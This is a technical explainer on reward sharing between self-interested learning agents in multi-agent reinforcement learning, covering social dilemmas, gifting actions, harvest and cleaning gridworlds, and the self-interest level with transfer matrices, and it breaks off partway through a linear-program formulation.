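# Reward Sharing Between Self-Interested Learning Agents: Incentive Design Without a Central Designer

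## What reward sharing is and the problem it is meant to solve

Reward sharing is a family of methods in multi-agent reinforcement learning in which agents give part of their reward to one another. In reinforcement learning, a program, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. When several agents act in the same environment and each learns only from its own reward, they often learn behaviour that leaves all of them worse off than they could have been. Sharing changes how much reward an agent gets from helping or harming the others, and so changes what it learns to do. The agents need not care about each other for this to work, since an agent may give reward away purely because the others then act in ways that bring it more than it gave up.

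### A Prisoner's Dilemma built from two rules

The smallest version of the problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving Social Dilemmas with Minimal Reward Transfer*, build its payoffs from two rules. A player who defects gains 1. A player who cooperates causes the other player to gain 3. The 3 comes from the game itself, so cooperating costs a player only the 1 it could have had by defecting. With A's payoff written first, the outcomes are:

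| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A *best response* is the action that earns a player the most, given what the other player does. Defecting is A's best response whether B cooperates (A gets 4 instead of 3) or defects (A gets 1 instead of 0). An action is *dominant* if it is a best response to everything the others might do, and here defecting is dominant for both players. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of actions in which every player is giving a best response, so nobody gains by switching alone. The only Nash equilibrium in this game is mutual defection. It also has the lowest *social welfare*, the sum of all rewards, which is 6 if both players cooperate, 4 if one does and 2 if neither does.

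Willis and colleagues call a game a social dilemma when it meets three conditions: the group's total reward is higher whenever an agent cooperates instead of defecting, an agent can gain for itself by defecting, and every agent prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In milder dilemmas, a player gains by defecting only in response to certain choices by the other player. In Stag Hunt, a player does best by cooperating with a cooperator and defects only for fear that the other will defect. In Chicken, the motive is greed, because a player does better by defecting against a cooperator but not against another defector. The Prisoner's Dilemma combines fear and greed, so a player gains by defecting whatever the other does.

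Whether a game counts as a social dilemma also depends on how welfare is measured. If a group's welfare were its lowest individual payoff, the Prisoner's Dilemma would no longer qualify, because cooperating with a defector lowers that payoff from 1 to 0.

### Markov games and independent learners

Most tasks for learning agents last for many steps. The standard model for them is the Markov game, which Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, define for any number of agents. At each step *t* the game is in some state $s_t$ and every agent chooses an action. The state and the joint action $\vec a_t$ together determine how likely each next state is, and each agent *i* receives its own reward $r_i(s_t, \vec a_t)$. Agents usually see only part of the state, such as the squares of a map close to them, and the game is then *partially observable*. An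 agent's *policy* is its rule for acting, which assigns a probability to each available action given what the agent observes. The agent tries to maximise its expected discounted return,

$$V_i = \mathbb{E}\left[r_{i,0} + \gamma\, r_{i,1} + \gamma^2 r_{i,2} + \dots\right],$$

where $r_{i,t}$ is short for the agent's reward at step *t*, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one.

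Cooperation in such a game is a whole pattern of behavior, and it comes in degrees. Researchers therefore label some policies cooperative and others defecting, have agents play them in different mixtures, and plot what one more agent would earn by cooperating or by defecting. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses this plot, called a Schelling diagram, to check that a game is a social dilemma. Its definition of a social dilemma is somewhat looser than that of Willis and colleagues, because it includes games in which the group does best when a few agents defect.

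The simplest way to train agents in a Markov game is to have each one run a single-agent algorithm on its own observations and rewards. These *independent learners* treat the other agents as part of the environment. This is a poor approximation because the other agents are also learning, so the environment keeps changing from each learner's perspective. The approximation also leaves out how each learner's behaviour affects what the others learn.

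In the running example, suppose A cooperates with probability $p$ and B with probability $q$. A's expected reward is $3q + (1 - p)$. If A learns by following the slope of its own reward in $p$, that slope is −1 at every value of $q$, so A moves steadily towards defection. The total reward for both players is $2 + 2p + 2q$, which has a slope of +2 in $p$, so the pair would gain twice as much from A cooperating more as A would lose. B moves towards defection for the same reason. A would earn more if $q$ were higher, but A can adjust only $p$.

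The problem is harder in the many Markov games where defection is rewarded immediately but does its harm much later. A learner then has to connect a good harvest now with an empty field several hundred steps later. Hughes and colleagues call this difficulty temporal credit assignment and distinguish it from the problem of collective action, in which no agent can reach the better outcome by changing its behavior alone.

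A social dilemma is easy to confuse with a failure to learn. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) studied a game called Externality Mushrooms, in which some mushrooms reward only the agent that eats them and others reward the group. Agents that learned the game with all players present from the start ate almost only the first kind. Each agent would have earned more for itself by eating the mushrooms that reward everyone, because eating a mushroom makes more of its kind grow. The agents had therefore failed to learn what was in their own interest, though the result looked like a social dilemma. Bad group outcomes alone are thus weak evidence of a conflict that reward sharing could remove.

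### Clean Up and Commons Harvest

Researchers test most methods of reward sharing in two gridworlds, simple video-game maps on which agents move from square to square. In both, an agent receives a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. Map size and the number of agents differ between versions; the figures here come from Hughes and colleagues, who used five agents.

Clean Up is a *public good* problem, in which someone has to give something up to provide a benefit that everyone shares. Apples grow in a field, but only if a separate river is clean enough. Waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 at each step until it covers 40% of the water, and at that level no apples grow. Each episode starts with the river in this state. Cleaning earns no reward, and an agent cannot pick apples while it cleans. An agent therefore earns more by staying in the field while others clean, but if no one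 cleans, no one gets any apples. In the seven-player version that Willis and colleagues used in 2025, at least two agents must clean at the same time to reduce the pollution.

Commons Harvest is a *common-pool resource* problem, in which the resource already exists and agents have an incentive to use it up. An apple regrows only if other apples remain near it. With three or more within two squares, an empty square regrows with probability 0.05 per step, or after about 20 steps on average. With only one, the probability is 0.005, or about 200 steps on average in a 1,000-step episode. With none, it is zero, so a fully harvested patch stays empty until the episode ends. The agent that picks an apple keeps all of it, while all agents share the loss of future growth. Cooperating here means leaving some apples unpicked, whereas in Clean Up it means doing extra work.

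*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early form of the harvest game and followed independent learners through training. For roughly the first 900 episodes, the agents wandered about and the apples stayed plentiful. Then the agents became good at harvesting and stocks collapsed. At the low point, they were collecting less than half as many apples per episode as they had when acting at random. From about episode 1,500 the harvest recovered, though the agents had not learned restraint. They were making more use of a beam that knocked other agents out for 25 steps, so fewer of them were harvesting at any one time. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents' behaviour was much less sustainable. A single agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably.

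The number of players matters a good deal. In 2025, Willis and colleagues ran experiments in which they added players one at a time. In Commons Harvest, all five training runs kept good outcomes with two to four agents and collapsed with five to seven. They argue that with each added player, an over-harvester bears a smaller share of the damage, until taking too much becomes worthwhile. Clean Up did not collapse, but its agents were not very efficient. In one recorded run, three of them cleaned at the start, left as soon as apples appeared, and came back only when pollution had stopped the apples growing again.

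Researchers still use both games. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rewrote them to run at least 50 times faster than an earlier standard version, so experiments can be repeated more quickly. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of five language-model agents, which could not communicate, on harder variants with hidden rules. All eight models tested, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, eventually exhausted the apples in the harvest game, and in the cleaning game fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning. In teams that mixed different models, one cooperative agent could keep the river clean to its own disadvantage, but no single agent could save the orchard. The hidden rules explain some of the difficulty, but agents that discovered them did not reliably cooperate. The problem is therefore not limited to agents that learn by slow trial and error.

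### Built-in concern and central planners

Reward sharing is any arrangement in which agents pass reward to one another. An agent might give a gift at a single step, a fixed fraction of all it earns, or an amount that depends on what the recipient does. The starting point is the *game reward*, which the environment gives each agent before any transfer. Two other remedies also change what agents maximise, and they rest on different assumptions about who controls the agents.

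One is to build concern for others into the agent. Hughes and colleagues gave their agents *inequity aversion*, a dislike of unequal outcomes that economists had proposed to explain human behaviour. In its basic form, agent *i* maximises

$$U_i = r_i - \alpha_i D_i - \beta_i L_i.$$

Here $D_i$, the agent's average deficit, is how far each other agent is ahead of it, averaged over all the others, with those that are not ahead counted as zero. $L_i$ is its average lead, calculated the same way. The weight $\alpha_i$ sets the penalty for being behind, and $\beta_i$ sets the penalty for being ahead. In the running example, defecting on a cooperator is then worth $4 - 4\beta$ instead of 4, so an agent with $\beta$ above ¼ does better from mutual cooperation, which is worth 3. But against a defector, cooperating is worth $-4\alpha$ and defecting is worth 1. Mutual defection therefore remains an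 equilibrium, and when both agents have $\beta$ above ¼, the dilemma becomes a Stag Hunt.

A related method, *social value orientation*, gives the agent a target ratio of the others' average reward to its own and subtracts a penalty when the actual ratio differs from the target. The ratio is expressed as an angle, which is 45° when both players receive 3 and 0° for a player who defects on a cooperator. *Prosocial* agents add the others' rewards to their own.

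These preferences help. Ordinary learners failed in both gridworlds of Hughes and colleagues, but in Clean Up, groups of five agents that minded being ahead settled into having two of them clean consistently. In the harvest game, a single agent that minded being behind was enough to protect the apples because it fined those who took too much, although the fines used up much of the group's reward. Hughes and colleagues also found that agents that minded being ahead were quite exploitable, and that cooperation in Clean Up needed most of the population to have this preference.

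This is a serious defect when agents have different owners. Suppose A's owner makes A prosocial and B's owner leaves B unchanged. A now maximises the sum of both agents' game rewards. Cooperating adds 3 to that sum and defecting adds 1, so A always cooperates. B always defects, so A receives a game reward of 0 and B receives 4. An owner who cares about game reward therefore has no reason to make an agent prosocial. Willis and colleagues make the same objection more generally in their 2023 paper, arguing that a self-interested party may not find it rational to adopt a motive that goes beyond the rewards of the game.

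Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) point out in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* that all these preferences also require each agent to read the others' rewards, which vehicles from different manufacturers have no reason to report. They propose that each agent learn a model of its own reward and apply it to what it sees the others do. These agents learned to cooperate in Clean Up and Commons Harvest without seeing anyone else's reward, although in Commons Harvest the agents that saw the true rewards collected more in total. The method does not give owners a reason to want their agents to have such preferences.

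The other remedy is a central authority that either trains all the agents on one common reward or gives them extra rewards from outside the game, as the planning agent of Baumann and colleagues does. A common reward has technical drawbacks, including "lazy" agents that receive their share of the total whatever they do. The larger obstacle is getting the parties to agree to either arrangement. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) decides against a common reward partly because self-interested parties may not adopt it. An outside authority needs both a budget and the right to change everyone's rewards, and when the agents belong to competing firms, it is often unclear who could have both.

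Funders have begun to write this restriction into their terms. In *Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents*, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks for methods that work while each agent selfishly pursues its own goals. It excludes work that needs control over how every agent is designed or trained, and work "where agents share rewards". The second exclusion seems to cover work that assumes the agents' rewards are pooled, since the foundation also invites proposals on payments and contracts between agents.

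### How giving reward away can pay the giver

A selfish agent A can profit from giving agent B a share of its reward because the transfer makes B's reward depend on A's, and so changes what B does. A built-in preference that makes A care about B's reward changes what A does instead.

In the running example, suppose that A commits before play to give B half of whatever A earns, and that B promises nothing in return. Defecting still earns B 1 more from the game than cooperating, but cooperating raises A's game reward by 3, of which B receives 1.5, so B cooperates. A still does better by defecting, so A earns 4 and B earns 0 in the game. After the transfer each has 2, twice what each would have had without the commitment.

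Any fraction between one third and three quarters, not just half, leaves A better off than before. If A gives a fraction $t$, B cooperates as long as $3t$ exceeds 1, and A comes out ahead as long as $4(1-t)$ exceeds 1.

If only one player commits to sharing rewards, only one cooperates and the total reward is 4. If both players hand over half of their rewards, each ends up with half of the total: 3 if both cooperate, 2 if only one does, and 1 if neither does. Cooperating is then the dominant strategy for both, and the total rises to 6. The players could keep more than half and still get this result. The *self-interest level* of a game is the largest share they can keep.

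The example relies on conditions that Willis and colleagues state in their 2023 paper. The agents must be able to transfer reward and must value it equally, as with money. The commitment must be binding, because once B has cooperated, A would do better to keep all 4. The transfer must also change what B does. If B keeps defecting, A gives away half of its reward of 1 and is left with 0.5.

*Mechanism design*, a branch of economics and game theory, studies how to choose payments so that selfish players produce a particular outcome. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes it as game theory in reverse, because the designer starts from the behaviour it wants and looks for a game that produces it. Reward sharing has no such designer, so the players have to set the payments themselves and make them out of reward they could otherwise have kept.

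## Adding a gift action, and deciding who pays for the gift

The simplest way to let learning agents reward one another is to add one more action to those they already have. *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) introduced this design. An agent that chooses the new action sends a fixed amount of reward, called a *gift*, to other agents, who learn from it just as they learn from the game's own reward. The agent has no built-in rule for when to give, so it must learn by trial and error, using an ordinary learning algorithm, whether giving ever increases its own total reward, as with any other action.

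### Where the gift comes from

The designer still has to decide who bears the cost. Lupu and Precup tried three rules:

| Rule | What the giver pays | Effect on the group's total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Budget-balanced | The full value of the gift, at once | None |
| Fixed budget | Nothing; the gift comes out of an allowance that each agent receives at the start of an episode | Rises by up to one allowance per agent |
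| Refilling budget | Nothing; the allowance starts at zero and grows as the agent earns reward from the game | Rises by up to a set fraction of the game reward |

Lupu and Precup call the budget-balanced rule "zero-sum" because the recipients gain exactly what the giver loses. Under the other two rules, an agent cannot spend its allowance on itself. Gifts received do not refill the allowance either, because two agents could then keep refilling each other's allowances.

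Both kinds of allowance bring new reward into the game, so they need an outside funder, which competing owners may not have. They can also make a result look better than it is, so it is safer to compare game rewards alone. Suppose each player in the running Prisoner's Dilemma always gives the other an allowance of 2. If both defect, each receives 1 from the game and 2 from the other player. Their combined total is 6, the same as for mutual cooperation, although neither has changed its behaviour. Lupu and Precup count gifts as part of an agent's return, so a fixed budget of 40 per agent could have raised the average return by up to 40 even if the agents collected no more apples.

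### When a gift gives a reason to cooperate

Budget-balanced gifts avoid this problem, but they do not automatically change anyone's incentives. In the running example, if A gives B an amount $g$ regardless of B's choice, B's payoffs against a cooperator become $3+g$ for cooperating and $4+g$ for defecting. B still gains 1 by defecting, so B still defects, and A loses $g$.

If A pays only when B cooperates, B gets $3+g$ for cooperating and 4 for defecting when A cooperates, or $g$ and 1 when A defects. B therefore does better by cooperating whenever $g$ exceeds 1. Yang and colleagues show that, in general, for a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same gap between the payoffs for defecting and cooperating, the gift for cooperating minus any gift for defecting must be greater than 1. A profits as long as it pays less than 3, which is how much it gains from B's cooperation.

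Suppose both players bind themselves to pay 2 for the other's cooperation. The game becomes:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now dominant for both. When both do it the two gifts cancel, so the promises cost nothing.

However, the payoffs in the table assume that the promises are made and kept. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of cooperation mechanisms for language-model agents, cites a 2005 result by Jackson and Wilkie that side payments do not achieve cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma when players commit to them unilaterally. A gift action is even weaker than such a commitment, because A can still keep the 2 after B has cooperated.

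### Helping agents choose between equilibria

Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, prove that this weakness is general in games played once. With $N$ players, the budget-balanced gifts change player *i*'s payoff by

$$-g_i + \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} g_j,$$

where $g_i$ is what player *i* gives. Whatever the others do, player *i* earns $g_i$ more by giving nothing. No equilibrium in which players choose definite actions can therefore include a gift, and the equilibria of this kind are the same as they were without gifting. Mutual defection remains the only equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

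Wang and colleagues therefore studied games that already have a good equilibrium, chiefly Stag Hunt. In their version, two players who hunt together get 2 each, and a player who forages gets 1 whatever the other does. A player who hunts alone gets −2, −6 or −10, depending on how risky the researchers made the game. The game has two equilibria, one where both players hunt and one where both forage. When the payoff for hunting alone is −6, hunting has a higher expected reward than foraging only if the partner hunts with probability above 7/8, so learners that start out uncertain usually end up foraging.

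They trained deep Q-networks, which are neural networks that estimate how much reward each action will bring, and let each agent attach a gift of 10 to its move. The table gives the share of 1,024 runs that ended with everyone hunting:

| Game | Without gifting | With gifting |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, −2 for hunting alone | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Two players, −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Two players, −10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |
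| Three players, −6 | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Four players, −6 | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Two players, −6, repeated for ten rounds | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Gifting helped most where hunting was riskiest, but even there about four runs in five ended in foraging. In the least risky game, agents did slightly worse with gifting than without it, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra actions made exploration harder.

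They attribute the gains to early gifts working like insurance, covering part of the loss from hunting alone. This is hard to reconcile with the one-shot game, where the partner chooses its gift without seeing the recipient's move. The gift therefore adds the same amount to the expected payoff from hunting as from foraging, like the unconditional gift in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The giver's own learning may be a better explanation, at least for the part of the paper's analysis in which agents follow the exact slope of their expected reward. Attaching a gift lowers the giver's reward by 10, so hunting and foraging without a gift both earn more than the agent's average. The agent strengthens both, especially the one it already chooses more often. An agent that begins by mostly hunting can then settle into hunting before the risk drives it away. This would also fit the paper's finding that larger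 gifts helped more.

Temporary gifts can be enough to establish lasting cooperation in Stag Hunt. Once both players hunt, neither gains by switching, so they keep hunting after the gifts stop. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains 1 by defecting as soon as the gifts stop. Gifts there must continue for as long as cooperation is wanted and depend on what the recipient does.

### Gifting in the harvest game

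Lupu and Precup tested gifting on a harder problem, the harvest game in which Perolat and colleagues had seen apple stocks collapse and then recover. Ten agents, each with its own deep Q-network, played episodes of 1,000 steps. Each agent had the usual knock-out beam and a second beam, with the same range, that split a gift of 1 equally among the agents it reached. The fixed budget was 40 per episode, and the refilling budget grew by 1 for every two apples collected. Agents could not tell one another apart.

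Agents without gifting and agents with either kind of budget all went through the familiar collapse, roughly between episodes 1,500 and 3,500, and it was equally deep and long in each group. Under the budget-balanced rule, the harvest dipped only briefly and reached its final level around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes earlier than in the other groups.

Much of this benefit had little to do with generosity. Early in training, agents explore by acting at random, and some of those random actions are gifts. Under the budget-balanced rule, a gift reduces the giver's reward, but only if someone is in range. Lupu and Precup think the agents therefore learned to knock out whoever stood in front of them, to avoid losing reward through accidental gifts. By the time the apples ran short, they could already shoot accurately. During most of the collapse period, they fired about a quarter as often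 as agents without gifting but kept more of their rivals out of play. All the groups ended with the same number of agents active at a time, so gifting changed only how quickly they reached that state.

There is also some evidence of real restraint. The researchers saved copies of the agents at different points in training and ran them with both beams switched off. Copies of the budget-balanced agents from episodes 1,500 to 3,000 harvested more sustainably than the rest and sometimes left isolated apples alone. Lupu and Precup credit gifts that encouraged restraint during training, but these agents may simply have learned less greed because they trained among more plentiful apples. The restraint did not last, and without the beams every group eventually stripped the orchard.

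Gifting fell to almost zero under all three rules. Agents with budgets still chose the gift action occasionally, but only as a way to wait after their budget had run out.

### The cost comes before the benefit

Gifting declines even where it could benefit the giver. One reason, according to Yang and colleagues, is how ordinary reinforcement learning assigns credit. An agent adjusts its behaviour to raise its reward within an episode. Giving a gift lowers that reward in the same episode, but the recipient changes its behaviour only after many learning updates, which usually span many episodes.

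The running example makes the problem exact. Let A and B again cooperate with probabilities $p$ and $q$, and suppose that whenever B cooperates, A pays it 2 with probability $h$. A's expected reward is

$$3q + (1-p) - 2hq.$$

The slope of A's reward in $h$ is $-2q$, so A learns to give less whenever B cooperates at all. The slope of B's reward in $q$ is $2h - 1$, so B learns to cooperate only while A pays more than half the time. If A always paid, B would end up always cooperating, and A, still defecting, would earn 2 instead of 1. But that gain comes from a change in $q$, which A's calculation holds fixed. Once B cooperates more, A benefits in every episode, including those in which it gives nothing, so A's learning doesn't attribute the gain to its gifts.

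Yang and colleagues saw the difficulty in a small game called Escape Room. In the two-player version, one agent gains 10 by leaving through a door, but only if the other loses 1 by moving to a lever. Giving the second agent a little over 1 would therefore solve the game. Yang and colleagues let ordinary learners see the other agent's choice and then give it some of their own reward. These learners solved the game in some of the 20 runs and failed in others. The agents that Yang and colleagues designed, which calculate how a reward will change the recipient's next learning update, came close to the best possible total reward.

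Giving is much easier to learn when the return comes quickly. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) describes a game in which players start with five chips each and may pass them to one another. Learned giving fell to zero, although two players who exchanged chips would have beaten the third. When the researchers replaced one player with a bot that returned gifts, a learning agent did learn to give. Lupu and Precup take a similar condition from biology, where reciprocal giving needs many opportunities and some way to recognise those who take without giving back. Their own agents all looked alike, so they could not tell which ones did this.

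Agents can fail to learn to give even when they lose nothing by giving. Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, built a task with two locked doors and a single key. An agent earns a small reward for opening its own door, and both earn a larger one if both doors open, so the first to use the key should drop it for the other. Agents give each other the key rather than reward, and dropping it after use doesn't reduce the giver's own reward. All the standard algorithms they tried opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. Dropping the key increases an agent's reward only once the other agent has learned to use it, and neither agent can see whether the other left it on purpose. When the researchers let agents see their own previous action, simple policy-gradient learners began to succeed, though unreliably, while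 the more specialised multi-agent methods still failed.

### Gifting against newer protocols

In *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication*, Kölle, Hager and colleagues (2026) compared budget-balanced and fixed-budget gifting with several other protocols. Pairs of agents played repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Chicken games for 2,000 episodes of 50 rounds each, with 15 runs per setting. Each gift was worth 1, and the fixed budget was 10 per episode.

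Budget-balanced gifting did poorly throughout. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents soon stopped giving and settled into mutual defection, as did agents with no way to give. In Stag Hunt, they did not learn to hunt when their partner had hunted, and in Chicken, one agent ended up exploiting the other almost all the time. The fixed budget helped modestly. Agents cooperated for short spells in the Prisoner's Dilemma and partly succeeded in Stag Hunt. By contrast, the best protocol in which agents exchange acknowledgement tokens as requests and replies reached mutual cooperation in more than 87% of rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

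The ranking deserves some caution because the agents were Q-learners running on simulated quantum circuits, the researchers did not test gifting in their harvest game, and Kölle helped develop the token protocols that performed better. Still, the agents abandoned budget-balanced gifts, which matches what Lupu and Precup saw with conventional networks six years earlier.

The size of the gift may also have made it less effective. In the running example, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, so a gift of exactly 1 for cooperating leaves the recipient indifferent. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers commonly set rewards between agents to 1 without analysing the choice, and show that a fixed amount can stop working when the game's rewards change scale. If every payoff in the running example were ten times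 larger, defecting would earn 10 more than cooperating, and a reward of 2 for cooperating would no longer change anyone's choice.

The outcome can be sensitive to the value of the acknowledgement tokens. *MEDIATE* (Altmann, Winter and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven token values in a game where agents collect coloured coins and harm each other by taking the wrong colour. A value of 1 produced high cooperation under the usual rewards but failed with scaled-down rewards. Tokens failed when their value was too small or too large, and the range that worked narrowed as the number of agents grew.

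An agent can avoid the scaling problem by giving away a fraction of its reward. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) uses budget-balanced gifts of this kind, with each agent dividing its reward between itself and the others according to its estimated relationship with each of them. The required fraction stays the same when all payoffs are scaled equally, so in the running example, A would still have to give B just over a third of its reward if every payoff were ten times larger.

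## Measuring how much reward must be shared

Agents that agree to share their reward must decide what fraction to share. If they share too little, they still do better by defecting, but if they share almost everything, an agent's own work hardly affects what it receives, and it may learn to do nothing. *Resolving Social Dilemmas with Minimal Reward Transfer* (Willis et al., 2024) shows how to calculate the smallest sufficient fraction for any social dilemma with a known payoff table. In 2025, Willis and colleagues estimated this fraction for the games Commons Harvest and Clean Up.

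### Reward exchange

The simplest arrangement treats everyone alike. Before play, all $n$ agents bind themselves to keep the same proportion $s$ of their game reward and to divide the rest equally among the others. Willis and colleagues call this *reward exchange*. An agent whose game reward is $r_i$ ends up with

$$r'_i = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

The first term is what the agent keeps, and the second is its share of what everyone else earns. The total reward stays the same.

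In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects gains 1 from the game and keeps $s$ of it. Defecting also costs the other player 3, and the defector would have received $1-s$ of that. Cooperating is therefore better when

$$3(1-s) > s, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad s < \tfrac{3}{4}.$$

If both players keep exactly three quarters, the payoffs become:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
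| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 1 | 1, 1 |

A's payoff now depends only on what B does, so A has no reason to prefer either action. If the players keep less than three quarters, cooperating is dominant for both. Willis and colleagues call this threshold the *symmetrical self-interest level* of the game and write it $s^*$. The higher the level, the less reward the players need to share to make cooperating dominant.

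The same reasoning works for any number of players. Suppose that defecting gains an agent $g$ and costs the others $L$ in total. The agent prefers to cooperate when its share of $L$ is worth more than the part of $g$ it keeps, which means

$$s < \frac{L}{L + (n-1)\,g}.$$

The self-interest level is the smallest value of the right-hand side across every agent and every situation in which that agent gains by defecting. The level is a fraction of the reward, so it does not depend on the scale of the payoffs. It also stays the same when the game is repeated a fixed number of times, at least if the players reason backwards from the last round. They play that round as they would a single game, so nothing they do earlier can affect it, and the same then holds for each earlier round.

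Stag Hunt and Chicken are milder dilemmas than the Prisoner's Dilemma, yet their level is lower, at 2/3, in the versions Willis and colleagues use. A player who defects when it is tempting still gains 1, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the other player loses 2 instead of 3, so a share of the other player's reward deters defection less. The level depends on the gain from defecting relative to the harm it does, not on how often defecting is tempting.

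### Equal division always suffices

If every agent keeps $1/n$ of its reward, it also gives $1/n$ to each of the others, and the formula reduces to

$$r'_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j.$$

Every agent now receives an equal part of the total reward, so each does best by making that total as large as possible. In a social dilemma as Willis and colleagues define it, cooperating always raises the total. Cooperation is therefore dominant for every agent, and $s^*$ always lies between $1/n$ and 1.

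Keeping $1/n$ amounts to training all the agents on one common reward, with the drawbacks that the first section described. The self-interest level shows how far from a common reward the agents can stay. A linear public goods game is a good example. Each of $n$ players has 1 unit and contributes any part $c_i$ of it to a fund. The fund multiplies the contributions by $k$, a number between 1 and $n$, and pays the result out equally, so player *i* receives

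$$r_i = 1 - c_i + \frac{k}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j.$$

A contribution of 1 returns only $k/n$ to the contributor, so without sharing nobody contributes. It also brings $k/n$ to each of the $n-1$ others, and under reward exchange the contributor receives part of that. Its overall change in reward is

$$s\left(\frac{k}{n} - 1\right) + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\,(n-1)\,\frac{k}{n} \;=\; \frac{k}{n} - s.$$

A player gains by contributing exactly when $s$, the fraction of their own reward they keep, is less than $k/n$, the multiplier divided by the number of players. With a multiplier of 2, this limit is one half for four players and one fifth for ten.

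Willis and colleagues use a version in which the fund multiplies contributions by $k_1$ up to some limit and by a smaller number $k_2$ beyond it. Players who keep between $k_2/n$ and $k_1/n$ of their own reward contribute only up to the limit. They contribute everything only if they keep less than $k_2/n$. Moderate sharing can therefore produce moderate cooperation, and the amount of sharing needed depends on how much cooperation one wants.

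### Giving different shares to different agents

Reward exchange is wasteful when an agent gives reward to others who have no influence on it. Willis and colleagues therefore also consider a *transfer matrix*, in which $t_{ij}$ is the share of agent *i*'s game reward that goes to agent *j*, and $t_{ii}$ is the share that agent *i* keeps. All entries lie between 0 and 1, and each row adds up to 1 because the row covers all of one agent's reward. Column *j* lists the shares that agent *j* receives, so its final reward is the sum of $t_{ij}r_i$ over all agents *i*, where $r_i$ is agent *i*'s game reward.

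Two three-player versions of the running example show how much this freedom helps. In both, a player who defects gains 1. In the *symmetrical* version, a player who cooperates gives 3/2 to each of the other two. In the *cyclical* version, a player who cooperates gives the whole 3 to one other player. A gives to B, B gives to C, and C gives to A.

Under reward exchange, the two games have the same level. Each player receives a fraction $(1-s)/2$ of what each of the others earns, so a cooperator gets back $3(1-s)/2$ whether the 3 it creates goes to one player or two. A player gains by cooperating when this return exceeds $s$, which happens when $s$ is below 3/5.

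With a transfer matrix, players of the cyclical game can do better. Only B gains from A's cooperation, so only B needs to give A a reason to cooperate. If B gives A a quarter of its reward, A receives 3/4 of a unit for cooperating, which is as much as A would keep from defecting if A kept three quarters. The same holds around the circle. In the symmetrical game, no matrix improves on 3/5. The best matrices are as follows, with rows and columns in the order A, B, C and the fraction in front multiplying every entry:

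$$T_{\text{symmetrical}} = \frac{1}{5}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T_{\text{cyclical}} = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the shares that the three players keep in the symmetrical game add up to $D$, the shares they give away add up to $3 - D$. A player cooperates only if 3/2 times the shares it receives is at least the share it keeps. Adding this condition over all three players gives $\tfrac{3}{2}(3 - D) \geq D$, so $D$ is at most 9/5, which is why the players can keep at most 3/5 each on average. In the cyclical game, a share given to the right player brings back 3 times its size instead of 3/2, so the same calculation gives a maximum average of 3/4.

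### Finding the best matrix

Willis and colleagues define the *general self-interest level*, $g^*$, over all transfer matrices that make cooperation dominant. The smallest diagonal entry of each matrix is the share kept by the agent that keeps the least of its own reward, and $g^*$ is the largest value of this entry across those matrices. Since reward exchange is one such matrix, $g^*$ is never below $s^*$.

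A *linear program* finds this matrix. Linear programming is a standard method for maximising a quantity when both the quantity and all the restrictions are sums of the unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers. Here the unknowns are the entries $t_{ij}$ and one extra number, $z$. The program maximises $z$ subject to four kinds of restriction:

- every agent keeps at least $z$, so $t_{ii} \geq z$;
- every entry lies between 0 and 1;
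- every row adds up to 1;
- for each agent *i*, and for each combination $a_{-i}$ of actions by the others,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} t_{ki}\,\big[\,r_k(C, a_{-i}) - r_k(D, a_{-i})\,\big] \;\geq\; 0.$$

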